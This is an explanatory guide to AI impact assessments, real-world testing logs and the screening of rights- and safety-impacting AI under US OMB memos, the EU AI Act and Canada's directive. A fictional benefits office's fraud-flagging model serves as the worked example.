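# Impact assessments and real-world testing logs for AI systems that affect rights or safety

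## What the assessments and logs are, and who requires them

An AI impact assessment is a written record of an AI system's purpose, data, expected benefits, likely harms, safeguards and test evidence. An organisation writes it before deploying the system and keeps it current afterwards. A testing log is a case-by-case record of a test, detailed enough for someone else to recompute the reported results. Governments have begun to require assessments, supported by some form of test evidence, for systems that help decide who gets a benefit or a job, or that could injure someone if they fail. US federal agencies and Canadian federal departments already work under such rules. In the European Union, similar rules will apply to private companies as well as public bodies from December 2027.

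### From a claim to a number that others can check

A fictional benefits office wants a model to flag applications for investigation. The software company that built the model is the provider, the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market. The office is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The office claims in its impact assessment that the model will flag fewer honest applicants than its caseworkers do now.

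Nobody can test that claim until its terms are measurable. "Fewer than now" requires a comparator, the existing process (usually human) against which the office measures the model. Here the comparator is the caseworkers' own choice of cases to investigate. "Honest" requires ground truth, the best available finding of what was correct in each case. "Trouble" can be measured as the false positive rate, which is the share of problem-free cases that the system flags.

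The office then tests the model in shadow mode, which means that the model runs on live applications and staff record its output, but nobody acts on it. The model scores 2,000 applications, and caseworkers choose which to investigate as usual, without seeing the scores. Investigators then check all 2,000 in full and find something wrong in 100. Of the other 1,900, the model flagged 95 and the caseworkers 152, so their false positive rates are 5 per cent and 8 per cent. The model also caught 70 of the 100 faulty applications, and the caseworkers caught 60. Another batch of applications would have given slightly different figures. The confidence interval for the model's false positive rate, which is the range of true values compatible with the result given the number of cases, is about 4 to 6 per cent. This is real-world testing, which means testing a system on the people or cases it will handle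 in use and under the same conditions, because the office used its own incoming applications under normal working conditions.

The testing log has a row for each application, with the model's output, the caseworker's choice and the investigators' finding. An auditor can use it to count the 95 rows herself instead of relying on the percentage in the office's summary. The summary alone wouldn't show her whether, for example, staff had dropped sixty awkward applications before calculating that percentage.

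A recount of the log checks little more than the arithmetic. If all 2,000 applications came from one town, the recount will still give 5 per cent, but that figure may be wrong for the rest of the country. An independent reviewer therefore has to compare the claim, the test design and the log. Then, in a step called risk acceptance, a named official decides whether to deploy the system despite the remaining risks, and signs the decision.

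A deployed system produces an operating log, a record of its own events and outputs. The log can show that the model flagged a certain application on a certain day. Unlike test evidence, it usually doesn't record whether the model was right, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it alone.

### Where "rights-impacting and safety-impacting" comes from

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies, to write minimum practices for government uses of AI "that impact people's rights or safety". OMB issued them on 28 March 2024 in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memo usually known by its number, M-24-10.

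*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces much of M-24-10's wording to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House white paper of October 2022. The three kinds of effect that make a system "rights-impacting" come from the Blueprint almost unchanged, and so do whole sentences about testing. Friedler helped to write the Blueprint and contributed to the memorandum, so this is partly an insider's history, but the paper prints the matching passages side by side and the resemblance is plain. OMB narrowed the scope, however. The Blueprint covered systems with the potential to "meaningfully impact" people, whereas M-24-10 covered AI only where its output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action, or (for safety) produces the action directly.

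Under OMB's definitions, AI was rights-impacting if such a decision concerned a specific person or entity and had a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on one of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- equal opportunities, for instance in housing, credit or employment
- access to critical government services

An AI system was safety-impacting if the decision or action it was used for could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Safety-impacting and rights-impacting systems shared a core set of duties, but rights-impacting systems carried extra ones, such as checks for discrimination and notice to people who received an adverse decision. For example, an agency that used AI to run a dam had to test the system but did not have to offer an opt-out, because the system made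 no decisions about individuals.

Three of the shared duties make up most of the chain of evidence. First, agencies had to complete an impact assessment. Second, they had to test the AI in a real-world context, under conditions that matched deployment "as closely as possible", and could not use it unless the results showed that it would deliver its benefits and that they had its risks under control. Third, they had to have someone with no direct part in the system's development evaluate it, reviewing at least the completed assessment and the test results. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the AI, though they could request up to one more year.

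### What the 2025 memorandum kept, merged and dropped

On 3 April 2025 OMB, now under President Trump, replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memo merged the two earlier categories into one, high-impact AI, which is AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It kept the impact assessment, the rule that an agency must stop using a non-compliant system, and waivers, which are written decisions to excuse one system from one or more required safeguards.

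| Duty | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test under conditions that mirror deployment; repeat at least yearly and after significant changes | Test before deployment, with an eye to "expected real-world outcomes"; later testing where feasible, with no fixed interval |
| Independent review | By the Chief AI Officer, an oversight board or another suitable office, with no direct part in development | By a reviewer inside the agency with no part in development; comments go to the official who accepts the risk |
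| Equity | Measure gaps in performance between demographic groups; reduce harmful ones; stop if a risk of unlawful discrimination remains | No explicit duty to measure gaps; record data on protected classes and plan mitigation of harms such as unlawful discrimination |
| Public notice | Plain-language public entry for each system; notice to people it affects, including after an adverse decision | Public inventory of AI uses remains; no duty to notify individuals |
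| Opt-out | A human alternative where practicable, except in fraud detection and some other investigations | None, apart from a conditional one in pilots |

Friedler and Selbst find more continuity than change between M-24-10 and M-25-21. They count about 14,700 words in the first and 9,700 in the second, and think some cuts may have been made only for brevity. But they read the cuts on equity as deliberate, since the words "equity" and "bias" are gone altogether. They add that the administration has rejected disparate impact, the legal theory under which a neutral-looking practice can be discriminatory because it burdens one group more than another. A model that wrongly flags one ethnic group twice as often as another, without anyone intending it, is a clear example of disparate impact. An agency that sees no legal issue there has little reason to break down error rates by group in its test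 results.

The change to independent review looks smaller. The 2024 reviewers were already internal, although *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the change as a widening to internal reviewers. Agencies can now choose which insider does the review. The newer rule is also stricter in one respect, because the person who signs for the risk must now receive the reviewer's comments.

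If the benefits office were a federal agency, losing the opt-out would make no difference, because M-24-10 did not require one for AI that agencies use solely against fraud. Losing the notice would matter, because in 2024 the office would have had to tell an applicant when the use of the model led to an adverse decision about her. Under M-25-21 she keeps access to human review and an appeal "when appropriate", but she may never learn that a model was used, and so may not complain about it. Complaints are one way an agency finds out that its test results no longer hold.

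The testing and assessment requirements in M-25-21 don't mention testing logs. OMB requires agencies to document their assessments and their compliance, and to develop processes for traceability "where possible" in later monitoring. An agency could probably meet these requirements with a summary of results. The agency's own practices or its contract with the vendor would then determine whether anyone outside the testing team could recompute those results.

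### Who must assess, and from when

The American rules cover only the government's own use of AI. The EU AI Act of 2024 also covers companies that sell or use "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those in listed uses, such as hiring or policing, and those that serve as safety parts of regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the Act's timetable in July 2026. Canada has the oldest of the three regimes, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Federal departments have had to apply it to new systems since 1 April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

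| Regime | Who must assess | Document | Test evidence | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies (M-25-21) | Agencies that use high-impact AI, except intelligence agencies and national security systems | AI impact assessment | Pre-deployment testing; comments of an independent reviewer | 1 December 2024 under M-24-10; M-25-21 practices due by 3 April 2026 |
| EU AI Act, as amended in 2026 | Providers of high-risk systems; deployers that fall under Article 27 | Technical documentation from providers; fundamental rights impact assessment from deployers | Documentation that demonstrates compliance; testing data that meet set quality criteria | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for products; 2 August 2030 for older systems intended for public authorities |
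| Canada's directive | Federal departments that automate decisions about clients, wholly or in part | Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which the department publishes | Tests of data and model for unintended bias before launch; peer review above the lowest impact level | 1 April 2020 for new systems |

The European Union's main duties for high-risk systems in listed uses, which are often stand-alone software, were to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation postponed them by sixteen months. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. In the recitals, the part of an EU law that gives its reasons, the legislators cite two delays. The technical standards and guidance that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for certifying systems. The legislators argue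 that keeping the original date would have raised costs unjustifiably.

These reasons concern readiness. The legislators did not conclude that the assessments were unnecessary, and they say they intend to keep the level of protection unchanged. The delay is hard to reconcile with that aim, because someone whom a hiring system rejects in early 2027 will have less protection than under the 2024 timetable. If the standards are late again, the same argument for delay will apply in December 2027. In the recitals, however, the legislators call on the European Commission to have the supporting measures in place in due time.

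If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties start, the duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The date of the first unit determines this, so the provider can keep selling units of the same type and model. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the benefits office were in an EU country and its model, classed as high-risk, went live in November 2027, the office would have until August 2030, or until the first significant redesign if that came sooner. A private employer that bought a hiring tool the same month would have no final date. Providers therefore have some incentive to launch early and then leave the design alone, even though software ought to improve with testing.

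Canada's approach is more mechanical. Officials fill in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring heavier duties. For example, Level I requires no peer review, Levels II and III require review by at least one outside expert, and Level IV requires at least two. Friedler and Selbst point out a weakness of scoring: a department can offset one kind of risk by mitigating another and end up at a lower level.

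The Canadian rules do more for outside checking than the American ones in two respects. Departments must publish the final results of the assessment, while M-25-21 requires agencies to publish an inventory of AI uses and summaries of waivers, but not their assessments. When a department licenses proprietary software, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also requires it to secure the government's right to access and test the system for an audit or investigation, and to let outside parties do so. Some details may have changed, because the directive comes up for review every two years. GCcollab's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a page on a government wiki, gives late spring 2025 as the publication date for a fourth review. The Government of Canada's *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026) still refers departments to the directive before they adopt AI.

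### How this differs from a privacy impact assessment

Many public bodies already write privacy impact assessments, but these do not replace an AI impact assessment. They cover what personal information an organisation collects, why, who sees it and how it stays secure. The benefits office could pass every privacy test, with lawful data and tight access controls, and still run a model that wrongly flags a fifth of honest applicants.

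OMB defines "risks from the use of AI" as those that come from relying on an output to inform or make a decision. The definition excludes risks to the privacy and security of training data and inputs, but it includes harm to someone's privacy through a decision. The AI and privacy assessments therefore overlap, and under M-25-21 the AI assessment should refer to the privacy one where relevant.

The other two regimes also treat the privacy assessment as a separate document. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new Algorithmic Impact Assessment after a significant change to a system, and lists the privacy impact assessment among the other documents that may need an update. In the EU, where a data protection impact assessment already meets one of the duties for the fundamental rights assessment, deployers may cross-refer to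 it or copy in the relevant parts. The benefits office would then not have to describe its data flows twice, but it would still need another source for the 5 per cent figure and the comparison with its caseworkers.

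## Deciding whether a system is covered

Under M-25-21, the US agency that wants to use an AI system decides whether the system is high-impact. If the agency decides that it is not, M-25-21 requires no impact assessment, pre-deployment test or independent review.

### The US screening procedure

OMB leaves the details of screening to each agency's Chief AI Officer, the official who oversees its use of AI. The definition of high-impact AI nevertheless implies five steps:

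1. Describe the output. The benefits office's model gives each application a score and flags the high ones.
2. Name the decision or action that the output feeds. Here it is the choice of which applications to investigate.
3. Ask whether the output is a principal basis for that decision, and whether the decision has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.
4. Check whether the use falls into a category that OMB presumes to be high-impact.
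5. Record the determination, the reasons for it and the official who made it.

OMB's definition of AI includes any model that learned from data, however simple, but excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Such software is therefore ruled out before the first step.

The second step is easy to get wrong. After a flag, the benefits office may have to decide whether to investigate and, some weeks later, whether to refuse the benefit. If the office names only the refusal, it can truthfully say that the refusal is based on the investigators' findings and not on the flag. But the flag largely determines whom the office investigates, and the investigation itself may require the applicant to hand over bank records and wait longer for her money.

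OMB doesn't explain what makes something "a principal basis". Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, written in early 2025 about the same phrase in M-24-10, argues that an output need only be an important factor in the decision, not the predominant one. The word "a" supports this reading because it allows for more than one principal basis. One practical check is how often the decision would have been different without the output.

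For the fourth step, OMB lists fifteen categories, which range from traffic control and industrial robots to hiring and biometric identification. One covers government benefits, including decisions on applications and fraud detection. OMB presumes that a listed use is high-impact if the AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. The more sensible reading is that the subject matter triggers the presumption and the agency then has to rebut it, since OMB notes elsewhere that AI can operate in one of these categories without being a principal basis. Read literally, the awkward wording would apply the presumption only after the agency had answered the hardest question, which is whether the AI is a principal basis.

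An official who rebuts the presumption must send the Chief AI Officer written documentation. The Chief AI Officer keeps a central record, supplies it to OMB on request and may reverse the determination at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of each determination with its justification, as far as law and government-wide policy allow.

### What human review can and cannot do

OMB states that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, but agencies have often reasoned otherwise. Just Security found that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) appeared to treat human review as grounds for exempting a system from the 2024 rules. For example, DHS decided that a border surveillance system that distinguishes people from animals and vehicles did not affect rights, because an agent looks at its output before acting. Yet the system's purpose is to start the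 process of finding and detaining people.

In August 2026, Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, made a more careful version of the argument in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). He accepts that oversight alone does not exempt a system. But he argues that if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, that review is the justification for the decision, so the AI output is generally not a principal basis for it.

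On this view, many common hiring tools can fall outside the safeguards, including those that screen résumés against minimum qualifications. Even a tool that ranks candidates can fall outside them if an official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers. Kupor also requires the official to consider the whole application and be able to reach the same result from the source documents. The use is still high-impact if officials merely approve the tool's outputs or if the recorded reason for a rejection only restates the tool's reason. OPM wanted to encourage adoption. Its blog post about the memo, *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, says agencies had been "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard.

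Kupor's test is better than the bare claim that there is a human in the loop, because an auditor can check the file for the official's own reasons. But OMB's definition depends on what serves as a basis for a decision, while Kupor's test depends on what justifies it, and these can differ. Suppose a tool screens 400 applications and recommends rejecting 300. An official who opens one of the 300 may find a good reason in the record to reject it, but she might have found an equally good reason to keep it if the tool had recommended that. The record justifies her decision, even though the recommendation did much to produce it. Kupor also writes as if the justification must come from either the official's judgement or the AI output, although OMB's wording allows both to be principal bases.

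If the tool saves the official a lot of time, she probably isn't reading all 400 applications in full, and the exemption no longer applies. An agency could check by giving officials the same applications with and without the tool's output and comparing their decisions. Kupor asks for sampling and quality checks on résumé screening, but not for this comparison. M-25-21 doesn't require an agency to test the tool before deployment once the agency has classed it as not high-impact.

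In *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, Alder (2026) reports a similar worry from Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. Anex-Ries welcomed the clear instructions but objected that a tool can greatly affect who gets a job and still fall outside the safeguards. Kupor's assessments are OPM's views and do not bind OMB, and M-25-21 prevails where they conflict with it.

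### Pilots and waivers

An agency with a high-impact system has two lawful ways to avoid some or all of the safeguards. It can run a pilot, provided that:

- the pilot is limited in scale and duration
- the Chief AI Officer certifies it, and the agency tracks the certification centrally
- people who may interact with the AI can, when possible, opt in and out with enough notice to make an informed choice
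- the agency still applies the safeguards where practicable

OMB gives no maximum number of months or people, so an agency has some freedom to decide what "limited" means.

The Chief AI Officer can also waive a safeguard. She must first assess the risks of the specific system in its context, then find in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risks to rights or safety, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Ordinary inconvenience does not seem to qualify. She can't delegate the decision, and she must report it to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary.

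Agencies seldom report waivers. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) looked at 20 compliance plans and found no agency that said it had approved one. By April 2026 the Department of Energy was using a waiver to excuse a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The department had also classed the tool as not high-impact, which meant it needed no waiver.

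Reclassification is easier, which is likely one reason for the rarity. An official can remove every safeguard at once by explaining in writing why a system doesn't meet the definition, and the explanation doesn't have to be renewed each year.

DHS has gone further with its own rules. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes a directive that took effect in September 2026 and lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any requirement in it, including its bans on uses such as improper large-scale monitoring or tracking of individuals. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objects that the officer can lift a ban indefinitely, without telling Congress or the public and without an independent check by the department's privacy or civil rights staff. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide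 policy, but Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, expects that any competent officer could explain away a conflict.

That limit should still matter for impact assessments and tests. M-25-21 is government-wide policy, so its conditions for waiving them still apply, including the written finding and the public summary. But M-25-21 doesn't list banned uses, so its waiver conditions don't protect the department's own bans, which is where Bowman's objection is strongest.

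### How screening went wrong in 2026

Successive versions of the public inventories show where agencies changed their minds. The changes below come from FedScoop's April survey and its article *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), which covers a July update by DHS. The safeguards were due by 3 April.

| System | Change | Reason given | Safeguard entries |
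|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department: Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 | High-impact to not high-impact | None reported | No longer required |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA): records management system | High-impact to not high-impact | None reported | No longer required |
| Customs and Border Protection (CBP): traveller identity tool | High-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not" | None | Erased |
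| DHS: Consular Consolidated Database | High-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not" | A search function, not a principal basis | Not reported |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE): licence plate tool | Back to pilot | None | Erased |
| Transportation Security Administration (TSA): Answer Engine | Raised to high-impact | None | Filled in, with appeals "not applicable" |

The Energy Department may well be right about its two Copilot tools, which are part of Microsoft's general office assistant. Staff who use Copilot to draft emails are not deciding anyone's rights. But OMB's test applies to how a product is used, and Copilot has many uses. With Copilot Studio, which lets staff build their own assistants, one team could summarise meetings and another could rank job applicants. A single entry for the product doesn't show which outputs the department considered. The EPA's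 records system raises the same question, since filing old documents is harmless but selecting the evidence that an enforcement officer sees may not be. Both changes came close to the deadline, which is suspicious but isn't proof of anything.

CBP's downgrade is harder to defend. The agency had filled in the safeguard entries for its traveller identity tool, then deleted them when it lowered the tool's status. A downgrade ends the duty to apply the safeguards, but it does not justify removing the record of earlier work. The deletion also removed information readers need to judge the downgrade. Unless CBP published its reasons elsewhere or had legal grounds to withhold them, it seems not to have met OMB's requirement for a public justification.

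The licence plate tool had been operational since September 2025 when ICE relabelled it as a pilot. OMB presumes a tool is high-impact when law enforcement uses it to track private vehicles over time in public spaces. The new label could be accurate if ICE had cut the tool back to a small trial with an end date, but the agency didn't explain the change. The deleted safeguard entries had read only "in-progress", so little information was lost. A pilot must still follow the safeguards where practicable, and the blank entries don't show whether ICE tried to.

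DHS wrote that the Consular Consolidated Database is an advanced search function for visa applicant data and that its outputs are not a principal basis for any decision. Outsiders can examine and dispute that reason. FedScoop notes that immigration officers use the tool when they screen visa applications, with facial recognition to detect fraud. If an officer refused someone mainly because of a face match, the search result would be a principal basis for that decision. DHS may have an answer, for example that officers always confirm a match from other documents.

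TSA's Answer Engine, a screening tool, was the only system in the July update to move up to high-impact. DHS gave no reason for the change but supplied information about the safeguards. Bowman credits the department for this but objects to the entry that calls an appeal process "not applicable", because the tool could contribute to someone being refused travel or detained.

### The European and Canadian tests

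European legislators start from a system's intended purpose rather than the weight an official gives its output. Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them (European Union, 2024). The benefits office couldn't rely on the exception for detecting financial fraud, because that exception belongs to the entry on creditworthiness. If the investigators are checking whether the applicant is entitled to the money, the office also seems to have a weak argument that its model only chooses which files to check and doesn't evaluate eligibility.

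The provider makes the classification, under the supervision of national authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales material promotes them. A deployer can take on the provider's duties by giving a general tool a new, high-risk purpose. If the office bought a general-purpose anomaly detector and used it on benefit claims, it could become responsible for the technical documentation. *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*, a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG, says that a provider can't avoid classification by splitting a system into modules. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

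Article 6(3) of the Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human decision. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, explains that producing a specific recommendation or evaluation is not preparatory work, and that a system that profiles people can never be exempt. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. A fraud-risk score for a named applicant almost certainly counts as profiling, so the benefits office could not rely on the exemption.

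A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. The European Union kept both duties in its 2026 amendments but deleted two items from the registration form, including a short summary of the provider's grounds. The provider still has to state which condition it relies on, and authorities can ask for the full assessment. Members of the public will be able to see in the database that a provider claims the exemption, but they will no longer see the summary of its grounds.

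Canada's test covers more systems. The Government of Canada applies its directive when five conditions hold:

- a federal department covered by the directive uses the system
- the department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified it since
- the system contributes to an administrative decision, which is one that can affect legal rights, privileges or interests
- it replaces or assists human judgement
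- it is in production, so that its outputs affect real clients

A system is covered even if an officer makes the final decision and the system only produces a summary or score that she reads along the way. The government's examples of administrative decisions include launching an investigation into someone's conduct, so the benefits office should look at the investigation as well as the refusal. Résumé-screening tools are also covered, in contrast to Kupor's approach. Rule-based software is covered if it replaces judgement, but a simple check of a statutory age limit is not.

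Pilots that affect real clients must also comply. The benefits office's shadow test would fall outside the directive because nobody acted on the model's output, but the office would have to plan for compliance before going live. A department that can't meet a requirement has to ask a government-wide review board for an exception, after a senior program official and the department's chief information officer approve the request.

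Canada's test can be this broad because its scoring tool then assigns lighter duties to minor systems. M-25-21 requires an agency to apply all the minimum practices to a high-impact system, unless it obtains an exemption, but requires none for other systems. Agencies therefore have a strong reason to argue about what counts as a "principal basis".

### A determination for the benefits office

Suppose the benefits office is a US federal agency and plans to show the model's flags to caseworkers, who will decide whether to open an investigation. Kupor provides sample wording for hiring tools in an appendix, and the office could adapt it as follows.

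| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | A score for each benefit application, and a flag on high scores |
| Decision it feeds | Whether to open an investigation |
| Effect on the applicant | Possible delay in payment; disclosure of personal records; possible refusal of the benefit |
| Principal basis | Yes. Caseworkers will use the flags to select cases. In the shadow test they selected 212 of 2,000 applications without the model, while the model flagged 165. Following the model would therefore have changed the decision for at least 47 applicants |
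| Presumed category | Yes: decisions on benefit applications and detection of fraud |
| Human review | A caseworker approves each investigation. This does not change the determination, because the flag may be her main reason for opening a case that she would otherwise have passed over |
| Determination | High-impact. The office will apply all minimum practices and seeks no waiver or pilot exemption |
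| Official responsible | Head of investigations, with name, signature and date; copy to the Chief AI Officer |
| Review | After any material change to the model, the flagging threshold, the workflow or the group of applicants, or if an audit finds that caseworkers use the flags differently from this description |

The figure of 47 is a minimum, because the caseworkers and the model will have disagreed about some of the other applications as well.

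The office could justifiably reach the opposite determination if it used the model differently. For instance, caseworkers could choose their cases without seeing any flags, and the office could use the model's output only for annual statistics on error rates. The output would then not be used in decisions about individual applicants. If a manager later used those statistics to select people for investigation, that would be a new use and would require another screening.

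## What a completed impact assessment contains

The benefits office has classed its model as high-impact, so it must complete an AI impact assessment before caseworkers start using the flags. OMB lists seven parts:

1. the system's purpose and expected benefit, compared with the existing process
2. the quality of the data and the capability of the model
3. potential impacts on the public
4. a schedule for reassessment
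5. costs and savings
6. the results of an independent review
7. the signature of the official who accepts the risk

M-25-21 sets no standard form or minimum length, so an agency could write something under all seven headings and still leave out the facts a reader would need to judge the system.

### The benefits office's yearly figures

The office receives 40,000 applications a year and estimates that 1,600 contain a material error, meaning one that changes what the applicant should receive. It has enough investigators to look into 2,000. The model would flag as many applications as the caseworkers do now, but different ones.

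| Per year | Caseworkers now | Model (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Applications flagged and investigated | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Investigations that find a material error | 500 | 700 |
| Investigations that find none | 1,500 | 1,300 |
| Material errors missed | 1,100 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 3.9% | 3.4% |

The false positive rates in the shadow test were higher, at 8 per cent for the caseworkers and 5 per cent for the model. That test covered only first-time applications, which contain more errors than renewals and which caseworkers flag about twice as often as the average application. The yearly forecast also includes renewals. The office has never run the model on live renewals, so it estimated that part of the forecast from closed case files. These files are weaker evidence because they contain reliable findings only for the people caseworkers chose to investigate.

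The gain also looks smaller over the year. The model cut the false positive rate by three percentage points in the shadow test, but the forecast shows a cut of only half a point. An office that wanted to impress its reviewers could report only the shadow test result.

### Purpose and expected benefit

OMB wants agencies to support the expected benefit with specific metrics or qualitative analysis, and to compare it with existing processes. An entry such as "The model will modernise our anti-fraud work and make it more efficient" would be weak because nobody could show that it was wrong. It also misdescribes the model, which looks for material errors, many of them probably honest mistakes.

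A stronger entry would read, "The model will choose 2,000 applications a year for investigation. We expect 700 of the investigations to find a material error, compared with 500 now." If the number is 550, the office will have to explain why. The entry should also state what the model is not for, which here is deciding whether to refuse a benefit. A later reader can then notice if the office has started to use the score for refusals.

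The office can truthfully summarise the forecast by writing that the model finds 40 per cent more errors, that it reduces needless investigations by 13 per cent, or that 65 per cent of the people it flags have no material error in their applications. Each of these leaves a different impression, so it is safest to give the counts for both processes, as in the table, and let readers calculate whichever percentage they care about.

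The entry should cite as evidence the testing log and a full year of the caseworkers' investigation records. The investigation records are easy to forget, but without them the office would be comparing the model's measured performance with a guess about its staff's performance.

### Data and model

In the second part, OMB requires a summary of the data used to design, develop, train, test and operate the system, including how the data were collected and prepared. The agency must explain why the data suit the intended purpose, describe any information about legally protected classes, and state whether it will publish the data as an open government asset. For benefit applications, it will almost certainly not publish the data.

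"The provider trained the model on high-quality historical data" is a weak entry, even if it is true, because the office needs to know which applications the provider used, from which years, and what the model learned to predict, called the target variable. OMB tells agencies to update assessments with "target variables that anticipate real-world outcomes".

Suppose the provider trained the model to predict whether an old case file contained a finding of error. Caseworkers find 500 errors a year and miss 1,100. If the provider treated every uninvestigated application as error-free, the training data would contain more than twice as many mislabelled errors as correctly labelled ones. The model would then learn partly to recognise errors and partly to predict which applications caseworkers tend to suspect. A strong entry would describe this problem and how the provider addressed it, for example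 by adding a random sample of applications that investigators had checked in full.

The office should be just as plain about the renewals. It could write, "We have tested the model only on live first-time applications. Our figures for renewals are estimates from closed files." This admission makes the assessment look less finished, but a reviewer who found the gap herself would reasonably wonder what else the office had left out.

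A common but weak entry on protected classes is that the model does not use race or sex. A postcode or surname can act as a substitute, so the office would have to compare error rates between groups to check for bias. That may require sensitive data it does not normally hold. In its July 2026 amendments, the European Union gave deployers of high-risk systems a legal basis to process such data in exceptional cases, when a check for harmful bias strictly requires it. The deployer must show that anonymised or synthetic data would not work, record why it needed the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The amendments do not require deployers to make this check, so an assessment should state whether anyone did.

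Much of the evidence for this part belongs to the vendor. OMB encourages agencies that buy AI to document its known limitations and the origin of its data, and to check that the vendor has not trained the system on the test data. If the vendor refuses access to the code, model or data, the agency must test in another way, for instance by querying the service or by sending evaluation data to the vendor and getting the results back. If the vendor runs the test, the entry should disclose that the vendor tested its own product.

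### Potential impacts and the harm entry

The third part covers effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and any planned mitigation. A typical weak entry would be "Some applicants may experience inconvenience. A human reviews every flag." A reader can't tell from this how many people are affected, what happens to them, or whether the review helps.

It is better to write a separate entry for each harm. The benefits office's entry for delayed payments could look like this:

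| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who | Applicants with no material error whom the model flags, especially those without savings |
| Which right | Access to a benefit to which they are entitled |
| How likely | About 1,300 of 38,400 such applicants a year, or 1 in 30 |
| How severe | High for people without savings, who may miss rent while they wait; lower for others |
| How reversible | Partly. The office can pay the arrears, but it can't undo an eviction or refund interest on a loan |
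| Safeguard | Provisional payments if an investigation lasts more than 14 days |
| Evidence | Testing log and closed files for the number of people; payment records for the length of delays. No evidence yet that provisional payments arrive on time |

The answer in the "how likely" field depends on which group is used as the denominator. Someone with a correct application has about a 3 per cent chance of a needless investigation, but once the model flags someone, there is a 65 per cent chance that the investigation will find nothing. If an office reports only the first figure, the harm will seem rare, and caseworkers who never see the second may treat a flag as near-proof of an error.

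The fall from 1,500 needless investigations to 1,300 is also a net figure. Some of the 1,300 will be people caseworkers would not have investigated, and in the extreme case all of them could be. The model makes these people worse off, and the office can count them in the testing log from its shadow test.

Investigators will also ask flagged applicants for bank records. This harm to privacy needs its own entry because it differs from the other harm in almost every field. It affects people with savings as much as people without, it is irreversible, and provisional payments do not reduce it. If the office put both harms in one entry, provisional payments would seem to reduce both.

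*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for EU-funded researchers in which assessors consider each right separately, rating the likelihood and severity of harm on a four-level scale. They do not use numeric scores or average the results across rights. The method appears to come from *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an ethics note that the European Commission published with a warning that it is not official guidance. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes a similar method in a free desktop tool from the Catalan data protection authority, in which users rate four risk indicators for each affected right.

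Keeping the ratings separate leaves officials without a single number for ranking their systems. But an average would make a severe effect on someone's income look milder just because the same system has good data security.

Organisations seem to find this part difficult. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, interviewed developers, vendors and users of AI in areas that included social benefits. *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) summarises FRA's finding that many organisations had no structured way to assess risks beyond data protection and non-discrimination, and gave little thought to the presumption of innocence, access to remedies or a fair trial. Access to remedies deserves an entry in the benefits office's assessment, because an applicant who doesn't know that a model flagged her can't contest the flag.

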